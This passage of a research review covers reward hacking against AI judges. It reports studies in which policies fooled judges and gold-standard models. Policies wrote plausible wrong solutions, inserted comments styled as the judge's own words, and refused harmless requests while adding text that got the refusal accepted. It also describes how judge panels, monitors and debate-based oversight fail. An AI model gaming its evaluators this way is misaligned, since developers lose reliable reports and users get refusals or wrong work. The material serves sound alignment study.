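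For five of the nine rewards, larger agents did worse on the true objective. In four of these cases the drop was abrupt, so testing only smaller agents would have given little warning. Longer training, finer control and better information also tended to lower performance on the true objective. In most cases the faulty reward and the true objective were still positively correlated, so that correlation was not enough to prevent the failures.

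Some of the five failures are debatable. In the blood-sugar simulation, larger agents lowered the patient's risk of a dangerous episode, but the insulin they used cost more than the hospital visits it prevented would have. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they defined the true objective for a patient who needs the cheapest treatment. Other faulty rewards did no harm. When agents in the video game were rewarded for surviving without shooting, larger agents flew better and also scored more points.

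These results don't necessarily contradict the 2022 curves. The agents differed in size by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand, but the two language-model policies differed by only a factor of five. The agents' rewards were also fixed formulas with a deliberate gap. In the terms Lyu and colleagues use, a larger agent can raise its exposure to an error by finding strategies that a smaller one never produces. If both policies can already produce the answers that fool a judge, making the policy larger adds little exposure.

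More recent experiments with language models mostly find that larger policies exploit the judge no more than smaller ones do. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, judged each answer against a list of criteria. When a policy began to receive credit for a criterion, the researchers asked three much stronger models whether the credit was justified. At all three policy sizes, the stronger models unanimously rejected about 39% of the new credits early in training and about 25 percentage points more by the end.

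*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that among policies that handle images as well as text, larger ones exploited faulty rewards somewhat less often. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, still had a hacking rate of 11.9% with the better reward and clean data. None of these experiments rules out a sudden change like the one on the highway, because a test at three or four sizes can easily miss a threshold.

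### Judges larger than the policy

If a judge only has to keep up with the model trained against it, making the judge larger than that model should bring little further benefit. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested this on short stories. They trained a model with 32 billion parameters on pairs of stories that people had posted on Reddit in response to the same prompt, to predict which story had received more votes. This model served as the gold standard and labelled other pairs of stories, which they used to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

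The policies had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, the policy wrote two stories, the judge chose one, and training made stories like the chosen one more likely. Every ten steps, the gold-standard model compared the policy's latest stories with those from other stages of training and other runs. The researchers turned these comparisons into Elo ratings, as used in chess.

When a 4-billion-parameter policy was trained against judges that gave only a verdict, its best rating was 1,488 with a judge of the same size, 1,549 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. The benefit therefore continued when the judge was more than three times as large as the policy. Across all such runs, ratings were about 136 points higher for each doubling of the judge's size, enough to win 69% of comparisons. This figure summarizes a few runs and does not predict what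 another doubling would achieve.

The researchers also trained judges that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. At every size, these judges had higher static accuracy than the verdict-only judges. Yet the policies trained against them were worse in seven of eight matched pairs, and their best ratings averaged 126 points lower across all eight. In five of the eight, the difference was larger than the variation from resampling the comparisons behind the ratings.

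The same thing happened with different versions of one judge. Its static accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3% during training, but an earlier version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the final one. A developer choosing between those two versions by static accuracy would have picked the one that produced the worse policy.

Training against one of the reasoning judges led to clear overoptimization. The policy and the judge each had 4 billion parameters, and between steps 320 and 460 the policy's rating by its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while its rating by the gold standard fell from 803 to 501. Larger policies' gold-standard ratings also peaked sooner against such a judge. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion one at about step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best when the recorded training ended. This fits the pessimists'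 expectation that a more capable optimizer finds errors faster, but there was only one run per size, and larger policies did better throughout the tested range when the judge gave only a verdict.

All of these rankings depend on a gold standard that is a learned model. Its verdicts matched the Reddit votes on 79% of new pairs of human stories, but nobody checked how well it judges stories written by a policy that has trained for hundreds of steps. It is also from the same model family as the judges and gives only a verdict, so it may be biased towards policies trained by verdict-only judges. Raychev and colleagues used a different model to compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of training. It chose the story from the verdict-only judges 42 times, which is too close to half to confirm or reject the ranking.

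Repetition in the stories is another reason for doubt. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated stage of a policy began with the same line. The gold-standard model received only two stories at a time, so it could not detect this pattern, but a person who read ten of them would notice it.

### The judge or the gap

A larger judge is both better at judging and further ahead of the policy, and either could explain why it holds out longer. If only the gap between judge and policy matters, developers have to enlarge the judge whenever they enlarge the policy. Haosen Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two explanations by training policies with different judges while keeping the gap similar.

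The two policies had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and solved 33% and 61% of a set of school mathematics problems. The judges were openly available models from several families. Each judge received a problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and had to say whether the solution was right. The policy's reward was the judge's confidence in "yes".

Before training, Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers. He then measured how many wrong answers it accepted as training went on. Judges differ in how many they accept at the start, so he corrected for this:

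fooled share = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀),

where F₀ is the proportion of wrong answers the judge accepted at the start and F the proportion later. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 16% of the smaller policy's wrong answers at first and 47% after a hundred steps. It could have got worse by 84 percentage points and got worse by 31, so the fooled share is 0.37.

The table lists all 12 pairs. The third column measures static accuracy as the chance that the judge, before training, scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The fourth column gives the fooled share in steps 101 to 150.

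| Judge (parameters) | Policy | Ranks correct above wrong | Fooled share | Steps until fooled share reaches 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 0.5 billion | 0.74 | 0.98 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 0.5 billion | 0.84 | 0.82 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 0.5 billion | 0.89 | 0.37 | 49 |
| Llama (3 billion) | 0.5 billion | 0.76 | 0.83 | 19 |
| Llama (8 billion) | 0.5 billion | 0.84 | 0.67 | 23 |
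| OLMo-2 (1 billion) | 0.5 billion | 0.76 | 0.99 | 13 |
| OLMo-2 (7 billion) | 0.5 billion | 0.83 | 0.85 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 1.5 billion | 0.68 | 0.97 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.65 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 1.5 billion | 0.87 | 0.41 | 45 |
| Llama (3 billion) | 1.5 billion | 0.70 | 0.80 | 34 |
| Qwen3 (0.6 billion) | 1.5 billion | 0.70 | 0.98 | 18 |

Within each family, the policy fooled the larger judge less. Across all 12 pairs, the judge's static accuracy correlated with the fooled share at −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). But size predicted the fooled share poorly between families. Against the same policy, the fooled share was 0.37 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 0.67 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and 0.85 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 judge.

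Wang measured the capability gap as the log-odds that the judge ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, minus the log-odds that the policy solves a problem. By this measure, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge was further ahead of the smaller policy (2.40) than the 7-billion-parameter judge was of the larger policy (1.49). If the gap determined how long a judge lasts, the 3-billion judge should have lasted at least as long as the 7-billion judge. But its fooled share reached 0.3 after 17 steps, while the 7-billion judge's took 45. A second comparison of the same kind, also chosen in advance, gave a similar result.

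This suggests that a developer gets more protection from a good judge than from a large gap between the judge and a weak policy. The time a judge lasted had a correlation of 0.51 with its static accuracy and 0.15 with the gap, but with only 12 pairs, the difference could be due to chance. In 11 of the 12 pairs, the judge was at least as large as the policy. The one smaller judge solved the problems about as well as its policy did, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the policies they judge.

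The policies in these runs learned to fool their judges without getting noticeably better at mathematics. Average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points in any pair, and against the weakest judge it fell from 33% to 2%. Wang repeated the training with rewards based on the correct answers. The larger policy's accuracy then rose by 5.4 points, so its earlier lack of progress was due to the judges. The smaller policy hardly improved even with correct rewards.

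Most of the wrong answers that the judges accepted were ordinary, fluent solutions with a mistake in them, unlike the strings of tokens that Howe and colleagues used. In one that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, the policy correctly calculated that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

These results come from small models and one kind of problem, with two to four runs per pair. The judges had to answer without first working through the problem. The study is a preprint, and Wang is its only author. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, turned Wang's designs into a plan for each stage, wrote the code, ran the experiments, computed the statistics and drafted the text. Wang reviewed the plans, and a digital fingerprint of each one, recorded before its runs, would reveal any later change. The study reports where it departed from the plans,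 and Wang read the sampled answers himself. In a check of 300 verdicts where the judge seemed to have been fooled, the policy's answer was right in 17. Twelve of these came from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge paired with the larger policy, and correcting them lowers that pair's fooled share from 0.41 to 0.37.

### Which improvements in accuracy carry over

A judge's static accuracy predicted its robustness fairly well in Wang's experiment but poorly in the short-story experiment. Lyu and colleagues also found it a poor predictor, since one of their judges was more accurate than the model it was built from but easier to exploit.

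The source of the accuracy may explain the difference. Wang used judges as their developers had released them, and the more accurate ones in each family were simply larger. Gao and colleagues trained all their judges by one method and varied only the size and the amount of data. They found weak evidence that two judges with the same error on test pairs withstand optimization equally well, whether size or data had reduced the error. The reversals came when researchers changed how they trained a judge, or trained it for longer on the same task. Extra accuracy therefore seems to help a judge withstand optimization when it comes from size or data, but may not when it comes from specialized training. This is an inference from a handful of studies, none of which was designed to test it.

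Raychev and colleagues describe one way the second kind of accuracy could fail to carry over. Their test pairs were human stories, but during training the judge compares stories from a policy that keeps changing. Two judges with the same number of errors can also push a policy in different directions, because some errors affect its training much more than others. A test on human stories doesn't measure either effect.

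Even for a judge without special training, static accuracy is an incomplete guide to how easily a policy can fool it. The 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 judge ranked correct answers above wrong ones almost equally often, but the same policy fooled the OLMo-2 judge considerably more.

### A strong judge with an incomplete checklist

In these experiments, larger judges usually failed less badly and often later, but no experiment showed that a judge could not be exploited. Some judges showed no decline by the end of a run, but even the longest runs lasted only a few hundred steps, so those judges might have failed with more training.

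Mahmoud and colleagues tested the strongest judge by repeating their training with GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available model with about 120 billion parameters, in place of GPT-4o-mini. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel of three stronger models on 92% of criteria, while GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. During training, the panel rejected 15% to 21% of the criteria that GPT-OSS-120B newly credited in medicine and 19% to 28% in science, and these shares did not grow. With GPT-4o-mini, they rose to 65% in medicine and 75% in science.

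A separate medical test that involved neither judge confirmed the larger judge's advantage. The policy trained against GPT-4o-mini did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained against the larger judge was still improving when training ended.

The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, but of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions. It gave credit when an answer met only half of a criterion, merely implied the required statement, or addressed the right subject without making the required point. A policy that learns to exploit one of these judges may therefore learn tricks that work on both, though less often on the stronger one.

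The policy also exploited a weakness in the checklist that no improvement in the judge could remove. On medical questions, the three strong models preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the checklist. When they judged the answers as a whole, they preferred the original model's on 78.4%. About 90% of the checklist's weight was for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors and other faults. The trained policy's answers had become more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

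Training with the stronger judge roughly halved the loss of overall quality in medicine and reduced it more in science. But each result comes from a single training run, and the panel consists of language models, which may miss the same problems as the judges. The researchers suggest giving more weight to faults or revising the checklist while the policy trains, but tested neither.

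## Do reasoning, panels or retraining make a judge harder to fool?

GPT-OSS-120B was the strongest judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, and its error rate did not rise during runs of a few hundred steps. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the same model as its gold standard and trained policies for up to 1,200 steps. By the end, an 8-billion-parameter policy had learned to fool GPT-OSS-120B, despite training only against a much smaller judge.

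### Judges that reason before they score

Liu and colleagues tested whether a judge works better if it thinks an answer through before scoring it. They had GPT-OSS-120B score answers to a wide range of requests on a scale of 0 to 9, and trained judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to give the same scores. Some judges gave only a score, while others were trained on examples of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning and wrote out their own before scoring.

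Policies trained against the score-only judges overoptimized regardless of the judge's size. Most eventually got the top score of 9 from their own judge while their gold-standard scores fell. With a larger judge, gold-standard scores generally peaked higher and fell later, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

The gold-standard scores of policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster. But when the researchers read over a hundred answers from one of the policies, they found the same trick throughout. The policy refused even harmless requests and added text that led the judge to accept the refusal as right. The researchers rewrote the gold standard's instructions several times to describe the trick, but the gold standard still failed to detect it.

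The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. GPT-4.1 is the judge in Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a standard competitor. It chose the policy's creative writing 89.6% of the time, which put the policy above Google's Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). On the benchmark's hard prompts, the same policy won only 39.1% of comparisons, but a policy trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers won 86.2%. Policies built from two other starting models scored lower on the benchmark.

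### When the gold standard fails too

If a policy fools both its judge and the gold standard, both scores rise and the policy appears to have improved. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers generally choose a gold-standard model much larger than the judges because human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture. GPT-OSS-120B, the gold standard, was about thirty times the size of the smaller reasoning judge, but a policy that learned to fool the judge could fool the gold standard too.

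Training the judges on the gold standard's reasoning seems to have been essential. When Liu and colleagues left that step out, policies still learned to fool the reasoning judge they were trained against, but the gold standard gave them low scores. This may be because a judge that learns to reason like the gold standard also picks up its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to exploit the judge learns to exploit the gold standard too.

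Accuracy on a fixed test set would not have revealed this. On such a set, the 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold standard was 85.9 out of 100 with that step and 85.1 without it. A 14-billion-parameter score-only judge, which also received criteria that the gold standard wrote for each request, reached 89.7, but policies trained against it still overoptimized in the usual way.

Liu and colleagues also varied how long the judges reasoned. Judges that wrote about 980 tokens per answer produced policies with higher gold-standard scores than judges that wrote about 40. This might mean that longer reasoning makes a judge better, or only that it makes the policy better at deceiving the gold standard. Raychev and colleagues found that reasoning judges produced worse policies, but their gold standard gave a verdict without reasoning. In both studies, the judges that worked most like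 the gold standard produced the policies that scored higher.

Tests that don't involve training a policy are somewhat more favourable to reasoning. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of answers that people had compared and changed surface features, such as length, confident tone or references to authorities, without changing which answer was better. They counted how often a judge that had chosen correctly switched to the worse answer. Three strong reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, switched 10% to 12% of the time. GPT-3.5 switched 35% of the time, and four smaller models trained as judges switched 24% to 42% of the time.

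The researchers attribute the advantage of general-purpose models partly to their larger capacity and partly to reasoning. Capacity may matter more, because Kimi K2, a large model that they don't classify as a reasoning model, also switched only 12% of the time. But the models differed in much more than size, and good training data can apparently make up for a smaller size. One reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on a large and carefully filtered set of preferences, switched 11% of the time on the nine kinds of change that applied to it. Another of the same size and accuracy switched 23% of the time.

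### Why a panel can share a mistake

Developers could also use several judges from different companies and accept an answer only if all of them do. This works well if the judges make unrelated mistakes. Three judges that each accept 10% of wrong answers would then jointly accept one wrong answer in a thousand.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou (2026) tested such a panel on school mathematics. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters wrote answers, judged them without seeing the correct ones, and trained itself to write more answers like those it had accepted. Zhou made it answer without working through the problems, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers for the judge to accept. Two rounds of this self-play raised the judge's pass rate from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose slightly and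 the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy did not widen.

The pass rate can exceed accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong. Here that limit was 79 percentage points, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy reached 73.5. When the model could reason before answering, it got 84% of problems right, and the gap after self-play was only about 9 points. As in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, a policy does the most damage where it would otherwise often fail.

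Zhou then showed the answers to a panel of three judges: the Qwen model itself, and a Llama model and a Gemma model that had taken no part in the training. In the run with the smallest increase, the panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers before self-play and 55% afterwards. The average after self-play across all three runs was 65%.

Judges from different companies can fail together. Suppose half of all wrong answers look implausible, and each of three judges accepts 10% of these. The other half look right, and each judge accepts 90% of them. Each judge therefore accepts half of all wrong answers. If their mistakes were unrelated, a panel that accepts an answer only when all three judges do would accept 12.5% of wrong answers. Instead, it accepts 0.1% of the implausible half and 73% of the plausible half, or 36.5% overall. If training teaches the policy to write only plausible wrong answers,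 the panel's rate rises to 73%.

A different voting rule doesn't help much. Zhou proved that if every judge is more likely to accept answers that look more plausible, an answer that nearly all of them would accept will also pass any voting rule in which an extra yes vote never causes a rejection. The proof assumes that the judges respond to the same kind of plausibility, and the measurements suggest that they partly do. After self-play, the three judges individually accepted 91%, 57% and 92% of the wrong answers. The panel accepted 55%, compared with the 47% it would have accepted if the judges' mistakes had been unrelated. By then, the larger problem was that the policy had become good at fooling each judge separately.

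Using the panel in training made the judges easier to fool. When Zhou rewarded the policy only for answers that all three judges accepted, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a larger Qwen judge outside the panel also rose, from 56% to 85%.

### Solving the problem first

Zhou found that the Qwen judge was much harder to fool when it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison. It then accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, even though it could see the policy's answer the whole time, compared with 72% when it was just told to recompute the answer and reject it if in doubt. When Zhou hid the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem, the judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones.

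A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so its false-positive rate can't be higher than its own error rate on those problems. That error rate was about 7% here. The judge that recomputed the answer had a false-positive rate far above this limit, so seeing the proposed answer must have influenced its calculation. When Zhou used the hidden-answer method as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics hardly changed.

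The method requires a judge that can do the task. This judge solved 93% of the problems, while the policy, which was the same model without the chance to reason, solved about 20%. A developer with such a judge could use its answers directly. On programming problems, Zhou had judges choose from sixteen programs and compared how often they accepted the program they chose with how often it worked. Writing a solution first reduced the difference from 38 to 23 percentage points for a judge with 8 billion parameters. For a judge with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the difference grew from 59 to 64 points.

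It also requires answers that a computer can check for a match. The town's evaluator could draft its own care plan before reading the planner's, but two good plans can differ in almost every detail. If the evaluator rejected every plan unlike its own, it would reject plans better than any it could write. If it instead chose the better of the two, it would be judging plausibility again.

For open-ended work, Zhou suggests that the judge could commit to criteria or tests instead of an answer. Liu and colleagues' experiment with criteria written in advance is discouraging, because the policies still learned to exploit the judge. But that judge scored without reasoning and had not written the criteria itself, so the idea may work better in another form.

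### Retraining for accuracy

A developer who finds that a judge makes mistakes can train it further on labelled examples. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tried this with verifiers for mathematics. Their task is easier than that of most judges, because they are given the correct answer and only have to check whether the policy's answer matches it. Simple programs can do this, but on varied problems they reject about 14% of correct answers, such as "180 minutes" when the expected answer is "3 hours". The researchers therefore had a language model recheck the answers a program had rejected.

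Extra training made a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters more accurate. It recognized 62% of the correct answers the program had missed, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. But after about 450 steps of training against this verifier, a policy began to earn rewards for single symbols and strings of nonsense. Its best average score on mathematics tests was 55.6, compared with 55.0 for a policy trained with the program alone and 57.3 for one trained with the verifier before its extra training.

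The verifier could also be fooled by such tricks before its extra training, although the policy did not exploit them then. In separate tests, it accepted an answer that was only an empty symbol about 24% of the time. The researchers suspect that their policy was too weak to find this weakness. If so, a more capable policy might have exploited the original verifier too.

Extra training for accuracy doesn't always have this effect. Another specially trained verifier, with 3 billion parameters, gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning. The policy trained against it didn't exploit it at any point in the run, and the tricks in the separate tests almost never fooled it. Reasoning may help a judge notice mistakes, but Huang and colleagues suggest that a misleading answer can influence the reasoning a verifier writes before its verdict, which gives a policy more to exploit.

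Larger models were usually harder to fool, but not always. A general-purpose Qwen model with 72 billion parameters accepted an average of 1.2% of the trick answers, while a version of the same size specialized for mathematics accepted 12%. A 32-billion-parameter model accepted one kind of trick answer 17% of the time, although neither a smaller nor a larger model in the same family ever did.

### Retraining on failures

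Developers can instead look for a judge's failures and train it on those. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automated this process. They trained an adversary with 8 billion parameters to write answers that the targeted reward model scored above average and another scored very low. The adversary succeeded against reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. In 79% to 100% of the pairs of answers that people checked, the targeted model had preferred the worse answer. The largest model gave high scores to text without punctuation.

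The researchers then added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data of a smaller reward model, each paired with an ordinary answer marked as better, and retrained the model from scratch. After two rounds of attack and retraining, their method no longer found successful attacks. Policies trained against the repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary one, but the total computation was about three times as large. The model's static accuracy hardly changed, rising from 83.3% to 84.0% on a standard benchmark. Adding many more attacks made the results worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar to one another.

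This is a substantial improvement, but it shows only that one kind of attacker could no longer find successful attacks. KataGo's repaired networks also beat the adversaries they had trained against and then lost to new ones. Bukharin and colleagues did run a fairer test by training ordinary policies against the repaired model, and those policies eventually stopped improving too.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested a proposal by the critic of Gleave and colleagues' essay to keep collecting ratings of the policy's current answers. In each of four rounds, a simulated human rater compared the latest policy's answers for each of 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a new reward model and trained a policy against it. The rater was a model with 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and the smaller reward models had 70 million.

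The critic's proposal largely worked. With the first reward model, the gold-standard score fell below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point, but with the fourth it stayed positive over the same distance. The gains became small after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Keeping the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the newest. Averaging the reward models from different rounds worked less well than keeping all the comparisons, although averaging did better with reward models of 160 million parameters.

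The policy also had to restart from its original state in each round. When Wolf and colleagues continued training a policy that had already exploited an earlier reward model, it did not recover, and its average gold-standard score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. This gives some support to the essay author's worry that rewarding bad behaviour, even briefly, can do harm that later corrections don't undo. The researchers attribute the failure to long training, which had made the policy's answers too uniform for further training to change them much, a simpler cause than deliberate evasion.

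### Who labels the failures?

A judge can learn from a failure only if a person or another system recognizes it as one. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the simulated rater was also the gold standard, so its corrections were right by definition. Huang and colleagues had answer keys. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* reports that retraining judges on altered answers reduced their biases with little loss of accuracy, but the researchers could construct those examples because they already knew which answer was better.

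To avoid the cost of human labels, Bukharin and colleagues treated strong disagreement between two reward models as a sign that an answer was bad. Disagreement was a fairly good guide to the quality of the answers their adversary wrote (a correlation of −0.70), but it was almost useless for ordinary answers (−0.05). The researchers acknowledge that the method also can't find an answer that both models overrate. Those are the answers that got past Zhou's panel, so retraining on disagreements would leave a panel's shared mistakes in place.

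A stronger model isn't necessarily a reliable labeller either. People who checked the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter reward model judged 83% successful, while the much larger Llama 405B labelled only 24% successful. Part of the difference comes from Llama's stricter test, which counted an attack only if the model chose the ordinary answer in both orders of presentation. But a developer who relied on its labels would have left most of these failures out of the retraining data.

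Retraining a judge on wrong labels can also make it worse. If developers had used the verdicts of the hurried readers in Wen and colleagues' study as training labels, they would have labeled most of the trained policies' wrong answers as correct. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would have reinforced the judge's errors.

Liu and colleagues discovered their policy's trick because anyone reading its answers can see that it hasn't done what the user asked. The sedative plan would be almost as easy to spot, since it mentions the sedative. Suppose instead that the planner proposes moving residents into small groups chosen so that nobody ever disagrees. Some raters might find this pleasant and others stifling, and the residents might not know who was right until they had lived that way for years. The town could collect as many ratings as it liked and still not know which ones to use as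 corrections.

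## Can a judge oversee a system more capable than itself?

A judge's failures become harder to recognize once a policy knows more than the people and models that check its work. Researchers who still expect oversight to succeed often argue that checking work takes less ability than producing it.

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, argued in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that judging work is generally easier than doing it. Football fans can see which team is winning without being able to play, and a buyer can compare smartphones without being able to build one. Leike also cited the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, where writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing one takes about 12. Two committees that judged the same papers still agreed on 77% of their accept-or-reject decisions.

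The NeurIPS figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The conference rejects most papers, and two committees that each rejected three-quarters of them at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Two committees can also agree and be wrong, as Zhou's panel of judges often was.

Leike himself gave some exceptions. Buyers cannot tell whether a nutritional supplement works, so the market is full of poor ones. Writing your own signature is easier than checking whether a squiggle is yours. He also warned that work designed to deceive may be much harder to check than ordinary work, and mentioned the exploits against Go programs.

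John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that checking a solution seems easier than producing one because people consider a biased selection of problems. They usually think of problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check. Outside that class, checking can be harder than producing. For example, it is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no method can tell for every program whether it will stop.

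In the discussion of Wentworth's post, one reader answered that an overseer doesn't need to judge every possible program, because it can send back any program it can't understand and ask for a clearer one. This works when a program is unclear by accident, but an optimizer may find a program that looks clear and still does something other than what it appears to do. The reader's better reply was that it is very hard to tell whether a large program has a security hole, but usually easy to confirm one that somebody points out. An overseer could therefore get a second AI system to look for holes. However, confirming holes never proves that none are left, and if people can't recognize some flaws even when shown them, they would rarely know that they had met one.

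### Two debaters and a judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed training AI systems by having two copies of a strong system debate a question in front of a weaker judge and rewarding the copy that convinces the judge. In one common version, the first copy proposes an answer and the second tries to show that it is wrong. In the town, a second copy of the planner would be rewarded for exposing flaws in the first one's plan. The evaluator would only have to recognize the problem with the sedative when the second copy explains it, rather than discover it unaided.

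Irving and his colleagues supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require. A judge with limited time who reads a proof from one source can settle the problems in NP. If two perfect players argue in front of the same judge, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE. That class contains every problem a computer can solve with limited memory and unlimited time, and almost all experts believe it is much larger than NP.

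In a board game that lasts 20 moves, with ten choices at each, a judge working alone might have to examine 10^20 lines of play to find out whether the first player can force a win. The judge could instead have two debaters play the game, with the one who claims a forced win as first player and the one who denies it as second. Then the judge only has to see who wins a single game.

The analogy depends on perfect play. Two copies of KataGo would debate a ring of stones poorly, because both would misjudge it in the same way. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gives a more practical condition, that models must get better at refuting arguments as they get better at making them.

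In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a case where this condition fails. Suppose the planner defends a plan with an argument of 1,000 small steps, and one of them is wrong. The critic may know from other evidence that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the bad step. If it challenges a step at random, it has one chance in a thousand of picking the bad one. It can truthfully tell the judge that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument, and the judge can't tell the two situations apart. The planner doesn't need to know where the error is either, as long as its argument is too long to search.

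Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) designed a form of debate meant to avoid this problem. One debater breaks a claim into parts, and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true, so it doesn't have to locate the flaw. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Brown-Cohen et al. worked out conditions under which such debates still reach the right answer. How often real arguments meet those conditions is an open question.

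### Training with a critic

Early experiments with debate had mixed results. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), short debates failed to help judges answer difficult reading questions, while later debates helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Some of that benefit probably came from debaters quoting the text, which would not help an evaluator that already sees a full description of the outcome.

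*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a critic protects a weaker judge while a policy trains against that judge. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the reward, and reward hacking means exploiting errors in that reward. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a policy of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash against a frozen judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The tasks were competition-style mathematics problems, and the researchers used the true answers only to check the results. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

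In the runs without a critic, the policy wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The policy's reward was the share of votes in favour. In the runs with a critic, the policy also wrote a short critique of the solution, which the judge read before voting. Its reward for the critique was the share of votes against the solution. If six of the eight votes were in favour, the policy received 0.75 for the solution and 0.25 for the critique.

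Without a critic, the policy soon learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. It began adding comments to its solutions, written to look like the judge's or the critic's words. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

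With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed well correlated with the truth for much longer, and the policy's accuracy stayed near its peak. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a policy trained on the true answers. The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the true answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

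The comparison has two weaknesses. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and trained the solver on only half of each batch. After the same number of steps, the solver in these runs had therefore had less opportunity to learn the judge's errors, which may explain part of the delay. The comparison also includes only three runs without a critic and four with one. The researchers put the probability that the critic raised peak accuracy at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

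Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The policy exploited this judge sooner. A critic still helped, and letting the solver reply to the critique raised accuracy further, nearly to the level the ordinary judge had reached with a single critique. The ordinary judge had gained nothing from the reply, so more debate seems to help mainly when the judge is weak.

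The arguments were often bad. The weakened judge's critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The solver replied with accusations and wrote in capital letters. Even so, the judge's verdicts were more accurate with the debate than without it.

### When the critic exploits the judge

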